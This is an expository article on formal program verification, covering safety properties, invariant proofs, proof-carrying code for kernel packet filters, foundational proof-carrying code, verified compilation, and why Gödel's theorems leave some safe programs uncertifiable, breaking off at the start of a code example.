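# Safety relative to a proof system: what can be certified, and how the prover's power limits provably safe software

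## Programs, proofs and the questions a machine can settle

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how programs behave. Much of it concerns safety in a narrow sense, in which a program is safe if it never does anything that a written set of rules forbids, such as writing to memory that does not belong to it. Engineers call a program "provably safe" when a proof system accepts a proof that the program never breaks these rules. A proof system consists of a fixed set of axioms and inference rules, together with a procedure for recognising proofs. A program that is provably safe in one proof system may have no safety proof in another with weaker axioms. The logic behind such proofs dates from the 1930s, and the methods for applying it to programs date largely from the 1960s and 1970s.

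A very small program can introduce most of the ideas. As numbers arrive, it stores them in an array B, a row of eight memory cells numbered 0 to 7, and returns to cell 0 when the row is full.

```
start:  i := 0
1:      wait for a number v
2:      B[i] := v
3:      i := i + 1
4:      if i = 8, set i := 0; in either case go to 1
```

The rules forbid only one event, a write to B[i] when i is outside the range 0 to 7. Such a write would overwrite data next to the array. A forbidden event is a violation, and an observer who can see i recognises this one as soon as it happens.

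### Safety and termination

A requirement that no violation ever occurs, on any input and after any number of steps, is a safety property. The term comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, whose *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) divided the requirements on a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. His example of liveness is termination, the requirement that a program eventually stops. Ten years earlier, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that an ordinary program stops and that, if it stops, its answer is right. Lamport later recalled that he had to generalise both properties because he studied algorithms in which several processes run at once, and few of these were supposed to stop.

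The array program is not supposed to stop either. It fails any termination requirement but is still safe. A program that loops forever and does nothing is also safe, so safety alone is a weak requirement.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P reaches a point after which no continuation could put it in P. P is a liveness property if every finite stretch of a run has at least one continuation that lies in P. "The program stops" is a liveness property, since a program that is still running may stop later. "The program stops within a thousand steps" is a safety property, because a program that takes step 1,001 has violated it, whatever happens afterward.

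Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program sorts the list and stops" splits into the safety property "it never stops with an unsorted list" and the liveness property "it stops". One proves safety by finding an invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the run, and typically proves liveness by finding a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever.

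### "Some" and "every"

Suppose a programmer mistypes line 4 and compares i with 9 instead of 8. The first eight numbers go into cells 0 to 7, and the ninth goes into B[8], which does not exist. One run with nine numbers shows that the program is unsafe, and anyone can repeat the run to check. Tests with eight or fewer numbers will never reveal the error, no matter which numbers are used or how many tests are run.

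Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, put this asymmetry into logical notation. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, after s steps on input x, has produced a violation. A machine can always decide whether this is so for particular values: it runs P for s steps and looks. The two statements of interest are then

- P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s), "for some input and some number of steps there is a violation";
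- Safe(P): ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), "for every input and every number of steps there is none".

Logicians call the first form, "some object passes a given mechanical check", Σ₁ (sigma-one), and the second, "every object passes a given mechanical check", Π₁ (pi-one). The Greek letters stand for sum and product, since "some" works like an endless "or" and "every" like an endless "and". The subscript counts blocks of unbounded quantifiers, so two "every"s in a row still count as one. "P stops on input x" is Σ₁, while "P stops on every input" needs an "every" followed by a "some", so it belongs one level up, in the class Π₂.

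A true Σ₁ statement can be proved by a single example, called a witness, which here is an input and a step count. A true Π₁ statement has no witness of this sort. A passed test establishes ¬Viol for only one input and one step count, so any finite number of tests leaves infinitely many pairs unchecked. Kang and Kim connect this with Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

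Checking every state of a real computer is impractical, even though the number of states is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle a verifier could list every reachable state and look for violations, and a complete list would amount to a proof. But 2ⁿ is already a 302-digit number for 1,000 bits, and ordinary machines have billions of bits. Kang and Kim conclude that, for a whole machine, the defender is in practically the same position as if there were infinitely many states, and needs an argument that doesn't require checking them one at a time.

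### Theories, proofs, checkers and provers

Such an argument must be made within some theory, which is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules.

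Robinson arithmetic, a deliberately weak theory of the whole numbers, makes a convenient example. It writes Sx for the number after x, so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three lines:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the second axiom.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the first axiom.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, by substituting line 2 into line 1.

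A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a finished proof, written as a list of lines. It needs no mathematical insight, because it only compares each line with the axioms and the lines above it, and it stops when the list runs out. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (Freund, 2023) works this out in detail by coding formulas and proofs as numbers. "p is a proof of this formula" then becomes a primitive recursive relation, so a machine can decide it within a number of steps that can be bounded in advance.

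A prover is a person or program that searches for a proof. The crudest prover goes through all finite strings of symbols in order of length and hands each to the checker. If the statement has a proof, this prover eventually reaches it. If not, the prover runs forever. Until a proof turns up, the failed attempts don't show which case holds. "This statement has a proof in T" is thus a Σ₁ statement, with the proof as its witness. A cleverer prover finds more proofs in the time available, but Kang and Kim show that any computable method of proposing proofs in a consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, combined with any computable rule for when to give up, will give up on infinitely many statements that do have proofs. This is true even if the method is a model trained on every proof ever written.

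The checker examines every line of the proof, so nobody needs to trust the prover. This lets a stranger supply a program together with its safety proof, an arrangement known as proof-carrying code.

A theory is sound if it proves no false statements, and complete if it proves every true statement its language can express. Logicians usually define completeness without mentioning truth, by requiring that for each statement, the theory proves either the statement or its negation. The two definitions agree for sound theories. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, which is a weaker requirement than soundness. An inconsistent theory is useless because every statement follows from a contradiction.

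Robinson arithmetic is sound but far from complete. It proves every particular case of the commutativity of addition, such as 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, but it does not prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y, a result Freund sets as an exercise. The gap between passing tests and being safe therefore also appears inside a theory.

The terms "sound" and "complete" also apply to verifiers, the programs that accept or reject code. A sound verifier never accepts an unsafe program, and a complete one accepts every safe program. A verifier can easily have one property without the other, since rejecting everything makes it sound and accepting everything makes it complete. A sound theory does not guarantee a sound verifier. Kang and Kim point out that a checker with a bug may accept an invalid proof even though its theory proves only truths, while a checker without bugs may enforce the rules of a theory that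 proves something false.

### How a finite proof covers every run

The ordinary way to prove Safe(P) is to find an invariant, a fact about the program's state that meets three conditions. It holds at the start of every run, every step preserves it, and it excludes a violation. For the array program the following fact will do, where "at line 2" means that the program is about to execute line 2:

*At lines 1, 2 and 3, i is between 0 and 7. At line 4, i is between 1 and 8.*

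The start is easy, because the program arrives at line 1 with i = 0. For the steps, one goes through the lines:

- Line 1 reads a number, or goes on waiting, and leaves i alone.
- Line 2 writes to a cell of B. Since i is between 0 and 7 there, the write stays inside the array and cannot overwrite i itself.
- Line 3 adds one, which turns a value between 0 and 7 into a value between 1 and 8.
- Line 4 turns 8 into 0 and leaves 1 to 7 as they are, so i is again between 0 and 7 at line 1.

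As for violations, only line 2 writes to the array, and at line 2 the fact puts i in range.

The check took six small observations and did not require running the program. It covers every possible input because it does not depend on the value of v. The axiom of induction extends it to every number of steps. By this axiom, if a statement holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Here the statement is "on every input, the fact above is true after n steps". Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, includes the axiom, but Robinson arithmetic does not. On the mistyped program the check fails at line 4, where i = 8 passes through unchanged and reaches line 1 out of range.

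The bare safety claim, "at line 2, i is between 0 and 7", is true in every run of the program, but it fails the step condition. It doesn't restrict i at line 1, so it allows a state there with i = 50, and the next step leads to line 2 with i = 50. No run ever reaches such a state, but the proof can't rule it out without an added fact about line 1. Most of the ingenuity in a safety proof goes into strengthening a true claim until each step preserves it.

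In his own note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport credits the idea of invariance to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft. Lamport's 1977 example closely resembles the array program. One process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, another takes messages out, and the invariant is that the number of messages stays between 0 and b. With two processes, either may take the next step, so the proof must also show that each fact about one process remains true after every step of the other. This adds checks but keeps their number finite, whereas the number of possible interleavings is enormous.

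### The limits of programs and of theories

The checks on the array program only involve adding one and comparing whole numbers. They fall within Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. This theory is complete and decidable, and an algorithm can determine in finite time whether any statement in its language is true. A machine can therefore settle all the checks without help. No such algorithm exists for whole numbers with both addition and multiplication, for reasons that go back to three theorems of the 1930s.

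One limit, due to Alan Turing, is that no program can take an arbitrary program and input and always answer correctly whether that program halts on that input. The usual argument supposes that such a program H exists and builds from it a program D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to check whether that program halts on its own text, then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly if H answers that it does not, so H is wrong about D. As Kang and Kim note, Turing's original 1936 version concerned whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which already resembles a safety question.

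The theorem still allows proofs in many individual cases. The array program, for example, clearly never halts. When a program halts, its finished run is a witness that it does. But no general method can also supply a finite, checkable witness for every program that runs forever.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that if a consistent theory T contains at least Robinson arithmetic and a machine can list its axioms, then some statement in the language of T can be neither proved nor refuted in T. Gödel coded proofs as numbers, so that statements about numbers could also serve as statements about proofs. He then constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to "G has no proof in T". If T proved G, that proof would be finite, and T could confirm by calculation that it exists. T would then also refute G, which would make T inconsistent. So G has no proof in T, and is therefore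 true. To show that T does not refute G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed that assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence.

Provability is always provability in some theory, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misunderstanding to conclude from this result, as people often do, that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. Adding G to T as a new axiom gives a stronger theory that proves G in one line. But the stronger theory has its own unprovable sentence, and so does every further extension whose axioms a machine can list, up to and including the set theory in which mathematicians do nearly all their work. G and Safe(P) are both Π₁ sentences, and for any such theory there are also safe programs whose safety it cannot prove.

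By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory with slightly more arithmetic than Robinson's cannot prove its own consistency. Consistency is also a Π₁ statement, since it means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. A different theory may well prove that theory's consistency. For instance, Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of the weaker theory that allows induction only for Σ₁ formulas. Freund doubts that a theory's proof of its own consistency would be worth much, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, and prefers to state the result as the claim that no theory proves the consistency of a stronger one.

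## How a proof system defines what counts as safe

A human reader can follow the invariant proof for the array program, but a computer can use such a proof only after someone has fixed its format, the rules it may apply and the exact statement it must prove. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code, which specified all three for ordinary machine code.

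Their setting was the kernel, the part of an operating system that has access to all of a computer's memory. A kernel can save time by running small pieces of its users' code inside itself. A packet filter, for example, inspects each packet that arrives from the network and decides whether to pass it on to a user's application. Inside the kernel a filter can discard unwanted packets cheaply, but a faulty or malicious one could overwrite anything. Proof-carrying code guards against this in four steps:

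1. The host, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer writes the machine code and computes its verification condition, a logical formula whose truth implies that the code is safe.
3. The producer finds a proof of this formula and sends it along with the code.
4. The host computes the verification condition again from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and runs the code if the check succeeds.

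After that the code runs at full speed, with no added checks.

### The safety policy

Necula and Lee's policies have three parts: a precondition, a set of axioms and inference rules, and a program that computes verification conditions. The precondition lists facts that the host promises will hold whenever it calls the code. The rules are those of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "some" and "every", plus rules for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. Adding a number to a value and then subtracting it gives back the original value only if that value fits in 64 bits, so the rule for this step requires a proof that it does.

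Necula and Lee define a violation using an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha processor. The imaginary machine reads from address a only if readable(a) holds, and writes to it only if writable(a) holds. Otherwise it gets stuck, with no next state. A program is safe if the machine never gets stuck running it. A real Alpha does not make these checks, but a safe program behaves the same way on both machines because every check would succeed.

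For packet filters the two researchers copied the rules of the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), an established system of the time. A filter may read the packet and a small scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump forward but not back, so it has no loops and always stops. When the kernel calls the filter, register r1 (a register is a storage cell in the processor) holds the address of the packet, r2 its length in bytes, and r3 the address of the scratch area. The main clauses of the precondition are:

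- r2 ≥ 64, since no Ethernet packet is shorter;
- readable(r1 + i) for every multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ i < r2;
- writable(r3 + j) for every multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ j < 16;
- the packet and the scratch area do not overlap.

### A packet filter worked through

Bytes 12 and 13 of an Ethernet packet give the type of its contents. The fragment below tests whether that type is IP, the ordinary kind of internet traffic. It leaves 0 in r0 if it is and a nonzero number otherwise.

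```
1   LDQ   r4, 8(r1)       r4 := the 8 bytes at address r1 + 8
2   SRL   r4, 32, r4      shift r4 right by 32 bits
3   AND   r4, 65535, r4   keep the lowest 16 bits
4   SUBQ  r4, 8, r0       r0 := r4 - 8
5   RET                   return to the kernel
```

The generator starts at the last instruction and works backward. For each instruction it computes a condition that, if true just before the instruction, makes the rest of the run safe:

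- Before RET, the condition is whatever the policy requires of the final state. The packet-filter policy requires nothing, so the condition is simply "true".
- Before an arithmetic instruction, it is the next instruction's condition, with the register's new value substituted for the register.
- Before a load from address a, it is readable(a) together with the next instruction's condition, again after substitution. A store works the same way with writable(a).
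- Before a branch that depends on whether a register is zero, it has two halves: "if the register is zero, the condition at the branch's target holds" and "if it is not, the condition at the next instruction holds".

Here the condition before instruction 5 is "true". Substitution changes nothing in "true", so it is also the condition before instructions 4, 3 and 2. The load adds readable(r1 + 8). The verification condition for the whole fragment is therefore

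*for all register values and memory contents, if the precondition holds, then readable(r1 + 8).*

Its proof takes four lines:

1. r2 ≥ 64, from the precondition.
2. 8 < r2, from line 1 by arithmetic.
3. 8 is a multiple of 8 and is at least 0, by arithmetic.
4. readable(r1 + 8), from the precondition with i = 8 and lines 2 and 3.

Some small changes to the fragment would leave it without a proof. A programmer might prefer to load from r1 + 12, where the needed bytes are, but the precondition covers only multiples of 8, so readable(r1 + 12) has no proof. This is why the fragment loads eight bytes from offset 8 and shifts. A load from r1 + 64 would need 64 < r2, which is false for the shortest packets. This problem arises in filters that look up a TCP port, the number that identifies the receiving service, because the port's position depends on a length field and can be as far along as byte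 76. Such a filter has to compare the position with r2 before loading, and the branch rule then allows the proof to use the result as an assumption.

Changing the shift in line 2 from 32 to 40 does not change the verification condition, so the old proof is still valid and the host accepts the program. The program now picks out the wrong packets but cannot harm the kernel. Necula and Lee rely on this to deal with tampering. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the proof no longer matches the code or the altered program is still safe.

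A verification-condition generator that works backward through code would never finish on a loop, so Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, has the producer attach an invariant to each loop. The verification condition then requires that the invariant holds when the loop is first reached, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies safety.

### The first experiments

Necula and Lee wrote four filters in hand-tuned assembly language and measured them on a 175-megahertz Alpha workstation, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University.

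| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. The checker was about five pages of C. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a prover that the two researchers called a toy. At first the prover often got stuck on simple arithmetic, such as the step from r1 > 0 to r1 ≥ 0, and a programmer had to supply the missing fact.

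The certified filters were faster than every alternative tested. BPF, which interprets a filter one instruction at a time and checks its memory accesses as they happen, was about ten times slower. The certified filters were about 25 percent faster than those made with software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. Necula reports that they were twice as fast as filters written in the safe part of the programming language Modula-3. Checking a proof takes time at the start, but the TCP filter's speed made up for this after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the roughly 1,000 packets per second on that network, 28,000 packets take about half a minute to arrive.

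Some of this advantage came from hand-tuning, not proofs. A compiler produced the Modula-3 filters, and the language had no way to tell it that packets have at least 64 bytes, so it kept bounds checks that a proof could make unnecessary. The fault-isolation filters also had a looser policy that let them read a whole 2,048-byte block around the packet. But the certified filters show that hand-optimised code can be provably safe, which was the point in dispute.

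The experiments were small, and none of the four filters had a loop. Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an IP header. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to certifying general machine code automatically. They noted that where a proof is hard to find, the producer can insert a run-time check to make it easier. BPF has since grown into a much larger language for extending the Linux kernel, and *Keel* (2026) provides a proof checker for that language.

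### Safe and certified

The host has a proof, but what it wants is a program that never causes a violation. Written side by side, the two conditions on a program P look quite different:

- P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s), "no run produces a violation";
- P is certified in T: ∃p Prf_T(p, Safe(P)), "some p is an accepted proof in T that P is safe".

The host acts on the second. It relies on its checker accepting a particular p because it cannot observe that P is safe, which is a Π₁ statement about infinitely many runs. The host needs the proof itself, so if nobody has found one, it refuses P even if a proof exists.

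If the theory T is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, every program it certifies is safe. Kang and Kim argue this by contradiction. Suppose T proves Safe(P) but P is unsafe. Then P produces a violation on some input after a finite number of steps. T can prove this by calculating those steps, so T proves both that P is safe and that P is unsafe, which makes it inconsistent. The result holds even if T proves false statements of other kinds.

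Necula and Lee's host checks a formula called the verification condition, which is not literally Safe(P). They connect the two with a theorem: if the rules prove the verification condition, then the imaginary Alpha never gets stuck when started in a state that satisfies the precondition. They proved this theorem by hand, once for all programs.

Safe(P) also means only what the formal policy specifies, and the checker enforces that policy even where it differs from the English description. In English, Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy restricts reading to the packet and the scratch area. The formal precondition, however, uses eight-byte words. For a 65-byte packet, it guarantees that the word at r1 + 64 is readable, so a certified filter may read that word even though its last seven bytes lie beyond the end of the packet. This is harmless if the kernel leaves some padding after each packet.

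### Why the rules must come first

A program P is certified only relative to a proof system T, so a producer who could choose T after writing P could certify any program by adding Safe(P) to T as an axiom, which gives a one-line proof. Kang and Kim therefore require that the formal system be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to be proved.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) shows that, in the notation it uses for logics, a single line can declare a constant that counts as a proof of every formula, including false ones. The host must therefore supply the axioms itself. It must also supply the statement to be proved, or an attacker could send a valid proof of something irrelevant. The host must supply the precondition too, because a producer allowed to write it could choose a contradiction, and a formula of the form "if the precondition holds, then …"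 would then be true for every program.

A host may still revise its rules between programs. Necula admits choosing the arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding new ones when a proof needed them. Adding an axiom never invalidates an old proof, and it may let the host accept programs that previously had no proof. It also changes what "certified" means for everybody, and Necula expected that widespread use would require all hosts to agree on one logic.

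Necula and Lee also considered letting the producer propose a whole new policy, which the host would adopt if it could determine that the policy guaranteed some basic notion of safety. The basic notion would stay fixed, but the rules for establishing it could vary. The host would therefore need a way to check the proposed rules.

### Typing rules inside the policy

The need for such flexibility was already visible in Necula's 1997 paper. It deals with assembly-language additions to programs in Standard ML, a language in which every value has a type, such as "integer" or "list of integers". An addition that mishandles these values could corrupt the whole program. Necula's policy therefore describes how one particular compiler, called TIL, arranges values in memory. Its rule for lists can be paraphrased as follows:

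*If v is a list of items of type τ, and v is not 0, then the memory cells v and v + 1 are readable, cell v holds an item of type τ, and cell v + 1 holds another list of such items.*

Using rules like this one, Necula certified a hand-optimised function that walks through a list and adds up the numbers in it. But the rule encodes a convention. Another compiler might put the rest of the list in the first cell and the item in the second. Its programs could be just as safe, but this rule would give no way to prove it. Appel and Felty (2000), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, object that a policy of this kind in effect forces every producer to use a single language and a single compiler. They also point out that the policy has rules for reading lists and pairs but none for creating them. A program that safely builds a list therefore has no proof under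 it. (Necula's example only needed to read one.)

The host has to trust every rule added to support a new compiler or operation, and a mistaken rule could let unsafe programs through.

### Deriving the rules from the machine

Appel and Felty's alternative, foundational proof-carrying code, removes typing rules from the policy. The host publishes a definition of the machine in higher-order logic. This logic can quantify over properties and functions as well as numbers, and with a few axioms of arithmetic it is strong enough for most of modern mathematics. The producer may introduce any typing rules, provided the proof sent to the host includes a proof of each rule.

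Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, gives the definitions. A machine state is a pair (r, m), where r gives the contents of the registers and m the contents of memory. A step relation specifies which state can follow which. For the instruction that loads register i from address r(j) + c, the new state (r′, m′) must satisfy

r′(i) = m(r(j) + c), and readable(r(j) + c), and nothing else changes.

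If the address is not readable, no new state meets these conditions and the machine is stuck, as in Necula and Lee's version. Two more definitions complete the policy:

- A state is safe if every state reachable from it has a next state.
- A program is safe if, wherever it sits in memory, the state in which it is about to start is safe.

These definitions mention neither types nor compilers, and the system has no verification-condition generator. The producer proves the second statement directly, usually using an invariant. Appel and Felty work through a two-instruction program that loads a number from the address in register 1 and then jumps back to its caller through register 7. Their invariant is that the program is intact in memory, that register 1 holds a readable address before the load, and that register 7 holds a safe return address before each instruction.

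Typing rules are still used, but as lemmas proved from definitions. Appel and Felty define "v is a pair of a τ₁ and a τ₂" to mean that cells v and v + 1 are readable, that the first contains a τ₁ and that the second contains a τ₂. The rule for reading a pair follows from this definition in a few steps. A compiler writer who used the opposite layout would write a different definition and prove a different lemma, without any change to the host.

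The host also has much less to trust. Appel reports that the verification-condition generator in one commercial proof-carrying system for Java was 23,000 lines of C, and a mistake in any of them might have led the host to check the wrong formula. Appel, Michael and colleagues later reduced everything the host had to trust to fewer than 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 specify the logic, the processor and the meaning of "safe", more than twice as many lines as the proof checker has.

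*A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* describes foundational proofs as much harder to construct than ordinary ones. By 2001, Appel's group had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs and still could not certify some common kinds of program. Appel and Felty's first model covered only data that never changes once created. The group was stuck for more than a year on extending it to data that programs can overwrite, because the natural definition required the set of all types to be larger than itself, and in 2001 Appel had only a tentative solution. A foundational policy puts no limit on programming style, but this doesn't help a new style until someone has proved its rules.

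### Type checking as certification

Many programmers already rely on a proof system without thinking of it as one. A type checker accepts a program if it can assign a type to every part by fixed rules. The record of these assignments, called a typing derivation, is a proof. A program is well typed if a derivation exists, just as a program is certified if a proof exists. In most languages the programmer doesn't write the derivation, because the rules are simple enough for the compiler to find it.

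A theorem about the whole type system connects "well typed" with "safe". It usually has two parts: a well-typed program is never stuck, and each step it takes leaves it well typed. Together with the initial type check, these parts satisfy the three conditions on an invariant for the invariant "the program is well typed". Every program in the language shares this invariant, so nobody has to invent one for each program.

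The types in Java's machine-independent code give a fixed and fairly coarse definition of safety. Necula and Lee observed that these types could not express that an array index is in range, so Java had to check indices at run time. The types also could not express a rule such as "this word is writable only if the word before it is not zero", which is easy to express in Necula and Lee's logic.

The correspondence also holds in the other direction, and the first proof-carrying systems used this. Their checker is a type checker for a small language called LF, in which each formula is a type and each proof of it is an expression of that type, so checking a safety proof means checking that an expression has the right type. Appel's plan for producing foundational proofs automatically also starts from types. It relies on a type-preserving compiler, which translates the source program's types along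 with the code at every stage, whereas an ordinary compiler discards them after checking. The compiler therefore outputs machine code together with a derivation from which to build its safety proof.

### Carrying proofs through compilation

Another approach is to prove the source program safe and compile it with a compiler that has been proved correct. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes. So if a complete C program is safe, its compiled code is too.

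Programs that mix languages are harder to prove safe. Linux, for instance, now contains parts in C and parts in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors by tracking which part of a program owns each piece of data. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two difficulties. First, a safety claim about a module normally covers everything that happens after it starts, including what happens after it calls other modules. A correctness theorem for compiling one module assumes nothing about how the others behave, so it cannot show that the claim still holds for the compiled code. Second, Rust's check gives only partial safety, since a program that passes it may still divide by zero.

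They deal with the first difficulty by defining what they call open safety. Each module has an interface, which specifies what must be true when another module calls it and what will be true when it returns. The module is safe if it never gets stuck as long as its surroundings conform to the interface. The proof uses an invariant private to the module, so other modules need not refer to it. Wu and colleagues proved that an extended version of CompCert preserves open safety from C to assembly, without changing the compiler or its existing correctness proof. They estimated that the alternative, adding types to all nine of CompCert's intermediate languages, would have taken several years.

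The definition addresses the second difficulty by specifying a class of errors that may still occur. One first proves by ordinary means that a module can go wrong only by, say, using memory after releasing it. The compiler's ownership check then rules out those errors, and the two results together give full safety.

Their test case is a hash map, a table for looking up values by key. Its array is implemented in C, the lists attached to the array are implemented in Owlang, a small language modelled on Rust, and the two modules call each other. To find a position in the array, the C code passes a key and the array's length to an Owlang function. That function divides by the length, so its interface requires the length to be nonzero. The interface also guarantees that the position returned is smaller than the length, which the C code needs to stay inside the array. Ownership checking cannot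 establish either fact, so Wu and colleagues proved them separately. They then combined the results for the two modules into a single theorem about the linked assembly code, with every step checked in the proof assistant Rocq. Owlang does not yet support borrowing, which lets a Rust function use data without taking ownership of it, so the method cannot yet handle most real Rust programs.

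## Why some safe programs cannot be certified

A consistent theory T certifies only safe programs, but it cannot certify all of them, because a machine can list the certified programs and no machine can list the safe ones.

### Listing programs

A machine can list the certified programs by passing every finite string to the checker in turn and writing down P whenever a string proves Safe(P). Every certified program eventually appears on this list. A machine can also list the unsafe programs by trying every combination of a program, an input and a number of steps, and writing down each program that produces a violation within that many steps.

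If a machine could list the safe programs as well, anyone could check whether a given program is safe by running both listings and waiting for the program to appear in one of them. No machine can do this, because Kang and Kim prove that no method can decide safety for every program. Such a method would also solve the halting problem.

The construction starts with an unsafe program Q, such as the mistyped array program. For each machine e, the program Pₑ first simulates e with no input, then behaves like Q if the simulation halts.

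- If e halts, Q takes over after the simulation, and Pₑ produces the same violation as Q, only later.
- If e never halts, Pₑ goes on simulating forever and never reaches Q, so it is safe.

Pₑ is therefore unsafe exactly when e halts. A method that always distinguished safe programs from unsafe ones would also determine which machines halt, and Turing proved that no program can do this.

The argument assumes that an unsafe program exists and that running a simulation before Q neither causes a violation nor prevents the one that Q causes. If no program can violate the policy, a verifier can accept everything. The second assumption holds for the array policy as long as the simulation keeps its data outside the array. It fails for the policy "stops within a thousand steps", because a long simulation is itself a violation. A verifier can check whether a program meets this policy by trying every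 case, since a program can read only a limited amount of input in a thousand steps. The argument also does not apply to Necula and Lee's packet filters, which cannot jump backward and so cannot simulate a machine that may run forever.

If the suppositions hold, no machine can list the safe programs. A machine can list the certified programs, so the two collections differ, and if T is consistent, it must fail to certify some safe programs. No machine can list these uncertified safe programs either, because combining such a list with the list of certified programs would give all the safe ones. There must therefore be infinitely many of them, since a machine can list any finite collection by printing a table.

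### A program that searches for a contradiction

Gödel's second theorem lets us construct a particular missed program, which the listing argument does not. Let T be Peano arithmetic, or any stronger theory whose axioms a machine can list, and let B again be an array with cells 0 to 7.

```
start:  n := 0
1:      n := n + 1
2:      if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, go to 4
3:      go to 1
4:      B[8] := 0
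```

Line 2 runs T's proof checker on n, which always finishes. Line 4 is a violation. If T is consistent, no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, so the program never reaches line 4 and is safe.

This short proof of safety assumes that T is consistent, and T cannot prove that assumption. The argument that T has no other proof of the program's safety goes as follows:

1. Suppose T proves that the program is safe.
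2. T also proves that if some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, the program will reach such a number and write to B[8]. This only requires following the loop.
3. Combining the two, T proves that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is the statement that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

So if T is consistent, the program is safe and T does not certify it.

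Researchers have written out such programs in full, usually as Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table with one row for each of its "states". In these examples, the violation is halting. An observer can recognise halting when it happens, so "never halts" is a safety property. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, took T to be ZFC, the standard set theory, and built a machine with 7,910 states. ZFC cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Their method would have needed a huge number of states to search ZFC directly for a contradiction, so the machine instead searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs. The logician Harvey Friedman had found that this statement implies the consistency of ZFC.

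Others then found ways to search for contradictions directly with far fewer states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record stood at 432 states in August 2025 and fell to 215 on 21 October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and formalised the result in Rocq with the help of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The machine halts exactly if ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, proves 0 = 1. ZF and ZFC prove the same statements about which machines halt, so neither can prove that this one runs forever. The search doesn't need to use all the axioms of T. In comments on these records, Ligocki and House explain that the 432-state machine leaves out one of ZF's axioms. A much weaker theory proves that the remaining axioms are consistent exactly if ZFC is.

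*The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a safe program that T cannot certify, using an argument that does not depend on Gödel's second theorem. The program searches the theorems of T and halts if it finds one stating that the program itself never halts. The recursion theorem, a standard result, lets a program refer to its own text in this way. Halting counts as unsafe here, so the program is searching for its own safety certificate. If T certified the program, it would find the certificate and halt, but a consistent T never certifies an unsafe program. So no certificate exists, and the program is safe because it never halts.

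As with Gödel's sentence, a stronger theory can certify a safe program that T cannot, but there is another safe program that the stronger theory cannot certify. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it certifies the program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, but it does not certify the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. One extension of ZFC proves ZFC consistent by adding an axiom that certain very large infinite sets exist. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine from February 2026 that this extension cannot prove to run forever.

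### The same behaviour in a different text

The contradiction search does nothing useful, so a host loses little by refusing it. However, the same search can deprive a useful program of its proof. Here it is inside the original array program, with one candidate tested on each pass through the loop:

```
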